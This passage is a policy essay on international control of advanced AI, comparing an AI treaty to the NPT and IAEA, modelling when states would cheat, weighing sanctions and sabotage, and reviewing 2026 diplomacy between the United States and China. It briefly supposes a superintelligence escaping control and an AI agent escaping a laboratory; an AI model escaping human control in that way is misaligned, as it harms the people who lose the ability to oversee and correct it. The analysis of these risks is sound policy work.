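President Eisenhower revived the idea of an atomic agency in December 1953, in a much weaker form. The IAEA began work in 1957. It promoted nuclear energy and inspected the material and equipment that states placed under its supervision. It owned no mines or enrichment plants, and states could go on building their own.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) gave the IAEA a larger job. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspection. The five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) could keep theirs, but promised not to help anyone else get them and to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every member kept the right to peaceful nuclear energy. A member could leave with three months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had put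 its supreme interests at risk.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in March 1970, almost 24 years after Baruch's speech. Ireland had begun pressing for such a treaty in 1958, the United States and the Soviet Union put forward drafts in 1965, and governments signed the treaty in July 1968. France and China joined only in 1992.

Washington and Moscow could agree on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) because each wanted to keep other countries from getting the bomb, and neither had to give up anything it already had. An exclusive AI project would require the largest sacrifice from the two strongest countries. They might find it easier to agree on an AI version of the NPT, under which both would continue developing advanced AI and all other countries would stop. That would slow proliferation, but it would not end the race between the two, which is what supporters of a joint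 project most want to end.

The NPT's record is better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea left it in 2003. South Africa dismantled six bombs and joined in 1991. Iraq, Libya and North Korea cheated while they were members, but only North Korea went on to build a weapon.

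The treaty was only one reason that states held back from building nuclear weapons. Germany, Japan and South Korea had less need for a bomb because the United States had promised to defend them, and American pressure helped to stop secret weapons work in South Korea and Taiwan. Later events gave governments reasons to regret giving weapons up. Ukraine handed over the Soviet warheads on its territory in the 1990s in return for assurances that Russia later broke. Libya abandoned its weapons programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader.

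The five nuclear powers kept their commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty less well than most other members did. The world's stockpile kept growing until 1986, when it reached about 70,000 warheads, and it is still about 12,000. India stayed out partly because the treaty let five states keep nuclear weapons but forbade them to other members, and countries outside a joint AI project could make the same complaint. The project would need to reliably give those countries something valuable from the beginning.

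An AI treaty would also need stricter withdrawal rules than the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets a state leave on three months' notice. That is long enough for one large training run, so a state should have to give much more notice and keep its chips under inspection after it leaves.

Even a willing American president could not promise that the United States would join, because ratifying a treaty requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The Senate approved the NPT easily in 1969, but in 1999 it rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, which President Clinton had signed and which is still not in force.

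### When cheating would pay

A member of an AI agreement might be tempted by a breakout, a dash to the forbidden capability before others could stop it. Suppose that undetected success would be worth G to the state and that getting caught in time would cost it L. If inspectors have a chance p of catching it in time, then

expected gain from cheating = (1 − p) × G − p × L

Compliance is worth zero on this scale, so a state does better by complying when the result is negative. That happens when p is greater than G / (G + L).

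| Value of success compared with the loss | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Half as large | 33% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as large | 67% |
| 10 times as large | 91% |
| 100 times as large | 99% |

Suppose inspectors catch 68% of violations, a rate that three fallible layers of checks might reach if some chips were unregistered. A government would then do better to comply only if it valued a successful violation at less than about 2.1 times what it would lose if caught. A government that expected superintelligence to bring it lasting military dominance would value success far more than that, and no ordinary penalty would deter it.

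Weak enforcement raises the detection rate needed to deter cheating. When G equals L, the required rate rises from 50% to 67% if detection still stops the project but the state escapes its penalty half the time. Wrongly punishing honest states also raises the required rate, because those states gain less by complying. In the same case, with full penalties and a 10% chance of wrongful punishment, the required rate is 55%.

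The model wrongly treats the state as a single actor that weighs its odds carefully. An army or a company might cheat without telling the president, and a president might care more about the next election than about G. Nobody can measure G or L, so the percentages are useful mainly for comparing arrangements.

The model's most important assumption is that a state would want the superintelligence it built by cheating. A superintelligence that escaped control would harm the country that built it along with everyone else. If the chance of this is r and the harm to that country is D, an undetected success is worth (1 − r) × G − r × D, which is negative when r is greater than G / (G + D). If the harm were ten times as large as the gain G, a state that put the risk above about 9% would do better not to cheat, even if nobody was watching.

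But this holds only if the state believes that its rivals have stopped. If a rival is certain to build superintelligence anyway, with the same chance of losing control, the state faces that risk whether it cheats or not. The risk then gives it no reason to hold back, and all that matters is who wins. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang write that officials in such a race might accept a double-digit risk of losing control because they considered falling behind even worse.

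An inspectorate would therefore deter states that wanted to win the race to advanced AI and reassure those that were afraid of losing it. To reassure them, it wouldn't have to catch every small violation, as long as it could show that no state was close to overtaking the rest.

A joint project might reduce the temptation to cheat more than a ban would. Under a ban, the first state to cheat successfully would have no competitor. If a joint project were at the frontier, a cheating state would have to catch up in secret, and members would have less to gain by leaving because they would share the project's benefits. But this advantage over a ban would shrink whenever the project paused for safety.

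All of this depends on leaders taking the risk seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they experience it directly. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that President Trump called warnings about AI taking over a "hoax" in a September 2026 phone call with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. For a leader who believes that, r is zero, and only detection and punishment would deter cheating.

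### What could happen to a cheat

Stopping chip deliveries would be the easiest penalty to impose, but a secret training run could finish before the lack of new chips had any effect. The penalty would have little effect on the United States, and it would hurt China less each year as Chinese chip factories improved.

Economic sanctions are broader and usually slow. UN sanctions made North Korea poorer, but it went on to build dozens of warheads. The countries that matter most in AI can also retaliate. When the United States raised tariffs in 2025, China restricted exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products need. The two governments were still discussing supplies at their September 2026 summit, CBS News reports in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The threat of a penalty would not be believable if the penalty hurt the states imposing it as much as the offender.

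The IAEA can't punish anyone by itself. Its board can report a violation to the UN Security Council, which can order sanctions or authorise force if nine of its fifteen members agree and none of the five permanent members vetoes the decision. The Council imposed sanctions on North Korea within a week of its first nuclear test in 2006 and tightened them several times. In 2022 China and Russia vetoed further measures, and in 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the panel that monitored the existing ones.

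The veto would be a more basic problem for AI, because the United States and China are the countries most able to build superintelligence and each could block any resolution against itself. Baruch saw the same difficulty, but his solution gave Moscow another reason to refuse the plan.

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included a clever way to prevent a veto from blocking sanctions. Any of the main parties could complain that Iran was breaking the deal. UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that decision. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, although Russia and China refused to recognise them.

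An AI treaty could apply the snapback mechanism of the 2015 Iran nuclear deal to chips. Suppliers would stop deliveries automatically when the inspectorate reported a serious violation, and would resume them only after a vote. The Iran deal's thirty-day delay would be too long, and a state could still ignore the result, as Russia and China did when UN sanctions on Iran returned in 2025. The United States and China would also have to accept in advance a penalty they couldn't block, and neither has shown any interest in doing so.

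*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain states. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, modelled on the nuclear standoff in which neither side can attack without being destroyed. If one state made a bid for superintelligence that threatened the others, its rivals would disrupt it. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then attack power supplies or data centres if that failed. Each state, expecting this, would hold back. The paper presents this more as a description of what powerful states would do anyway than as a treaty to negotiate.

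Unlike the other penalties, sabotage can take effect before a project succeeds and doesn't need anyone's vote. But the attacker must know that the project exists and how far it has got. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. They also find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looked harmless. They think either might risk war if the other's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion, as the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. By then, an attack might be too late.

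Past attacks on nuclear programs suggest that sabotage delays a program and may make the targeted state more determined. The Stuxnet computer worm, generally attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges in 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them. After Israeli aircraft bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, Iraq expanded its nuclear program and hid it.

A government left out of the joint project could also sabotage it, by attacking the data centres or stealing the model weights. It would have good reason to see an exclusive programme run by its rivals as the sort of bid for dominance that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe. Admitting China, or at least giving it a share in the power to shut the project down, would protect the project as well as make it fairer.

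### What governments offered in 2026

Pressure for an agreement came largely from people who build or study AI. In September 2025 a campaign supported by former heads of state and Nobel laureates asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross (Global Call for AI Red Lines, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). A month later the AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and thousands of others signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supported it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be safe.

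The Arms Control Association reports in *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* that more than 1,300 AI developers and corporate leaders signed an appeal called "Pacing the Frontier" on 29 July 2026, warning that they could be close to automating AI research. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed slowing development so that safety work could keep up. He wanted independent evaluators inside AI companies, common safety standards among developers and more cooperation between governments. Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, supported him.

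Neither the United States nor China, the two governments that matter most, agreed. Trump told Huang that the United States had to beat China. Asked about the proposals, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026).

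Amodei's other views made it easy for China to reject his call for a slowdown. NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call* points out that he also wants the United States to keep its lead and tighten export controls on China. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that the slowdown was meant mainly for Chinese companies. Beijing did not reject safety rules in general. Mint reports that China's internet regulator had just updated its AI safety framework, which calls for monitoring whether people could lose control of the technology.

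Smaller countries went further. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), which asks companies to accept mandatory testing before they release a model and governments to share reports of serious incidents. It also asks UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

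The 22 signatories were the head of the European Commission and leaders from 20 countries, including both Finland's president and its prime minister. News reports often mistakenly described them as 22 countries. Hindustan Times notes in *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) that the United States, China, Britain and France were all absent at the launch. Of the nine founders in "Intelsat for AGI", only Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands signed. The Netherlands matters more than its size suggests because ASML is based there.

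The call cautiously supports the proposed inspectorate, but it leaves out the joint project and does not ask anyone to slow down. According to the Greek site Enikos (*AI*), Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, told Politico that he would prefer a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to leave the question open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because the UN was involved. Norway's prime minister hoped that Britain would take the matter up when it chaired the G20, a group of large economies.

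In his speech to the UN General Assembly the day after the launch, Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Aguirre's *Statement* (2026) for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on AI, contrasts the speech with the next day's Security Council meeting. There, Altman, Amodei and the head of Hugging Face asked for common testing standards and better disclosure of incidents. At home, the Trump administration relied on a voluntary White House accord with AI companies.

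Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed on their AI dialogue and incident channel in Washington that same week. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI agent's escape from a laboratory might qualify, but the company would have to report it to its government, which would then have to admit it to a rival.

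After the summit, Trump said he would not go further because the United States was at least a year ahead. CBS News quotes him as saying that "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other". Epoch AI's measurements of open-weight models, the best of which are mostly Chinese, suggest a shorter lead of four to eight months. Either way, his reasoning leaves little room for a joint project, because the leader refuses to share while it is ahead and the country behind has no reason to stop while it can still catch up.

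By November the dialogue's agenda had grown slightly. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, The Straits Times reports in *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (2026). Both governments promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. American limits on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the same day.

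Bessent later said that the presidents had also agreed in Shenzhen that people must always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. Without a text, neither government can check what the other thinks it promised. Trump also repeated in Shenzhen that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation".

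Five days later the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The NPT took almost three years to go from the superpowers' first drafts to signature, even though both superpowers supported it. Guterres's successor will have to pursue his deadline while one of the two main powers openly opposes any global regulation.

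American politics could change faster than the diplomacy. Trump's party lost ground in the November elections, and he has two years left in office. That month Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. She was responding to an essay by Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, who wrote that he found it hard to imagine people controlling a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are. A new president could reverse American policy in January 2029, but that may be too late by Altman's forecast.

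### Why smaller states might join

Countries without leading AI companies have their own reasons to want a joint project. Uppsala University (2026) describes their dilemma in a memo on what it calls "AI bridge powers". They can use foreign AI and depend on a government that may cut them off, or use less of it and risk falling behind economically and militarily. The memo suggests they pool their computing power, energy, talent and data to build competitive models together.

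American policy in 2026 strengthened this argument. The June access order cut foreign users off from two leading models overnight. The US government also blocked British testers' early access to some American models. It has since lifted that block, but the British now know that it can impose one again.

But a project of this kind would be another competitor and would not stop anyone else. Its members would want it mainly for independence, so they might be reluctant to accept an exclusive American-led project that made them dependent again. They could still help bring one about, because a group that included the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would control equipment and memory that every AI developer needs, and could bargain with both Washington and Beijing for inspection in return for supplies. None of the three has proposed doing this, and Japan and South Korea didn't even sign the Finnish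 and Norwegian call.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

If China were already making an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, it would be unlikely to stop, and other states would be unwise to stop alone. Rendall and colleagues find little sign of such an attempt. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and China's leaders do not talk in public as if they were trying to build it first. They cite Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that American companies and officials have created and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Some of them believe it, but AI companies also benefit, because they can use fear of China to argue against regulation.

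China's behaviour supports this view. Its companies give away the weights of many of their best models, which would be odd if China were pursuing AI as a decisive secret weapon. Its government also left about 600,000 Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong while it protected the market for domestic ones. It would probably have taken every chip it could get if it expected the first superintelligence to decide the country's future.

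Some evidence suggests that China may be racing to build advanced AI. Alibaba's chief executive said in September 2025 that artificial superintelligence was his company's ultimate goal. The Chinese government treats AI as an important source of economic growth and national power. In December 2026 Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not hold AI back over "one concern or another" (Faisal, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, 2026). A well-hidden state programme would also look much the same from outside as no programme, so public evidence can show that China has not announced a race but not that it has ruled one out.

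China seems to be competing hard to build and sell AI without a crash programme for superintelligence. This gives the United States a good reason not to start one, since doing so could provoke China into following. It is weaker evidence that China would join an exclusive project. Chinese companies could reach a forbidden level of capability through ordinary commercial competition, and the Chinese government may refuse to let foreigners decide what those companies can build, even if it doesn't want to race.

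Cooperation on safety would require much less of both countries. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because a stolen or misused Soviet bomb would have endangered Americans too. Rendall and colleagues argue that alignment methods are similar, since no country gains when a rival loses control of its AI. Either government could begin by publishing what it knows, without a treaty, inspections or the other's agreement.
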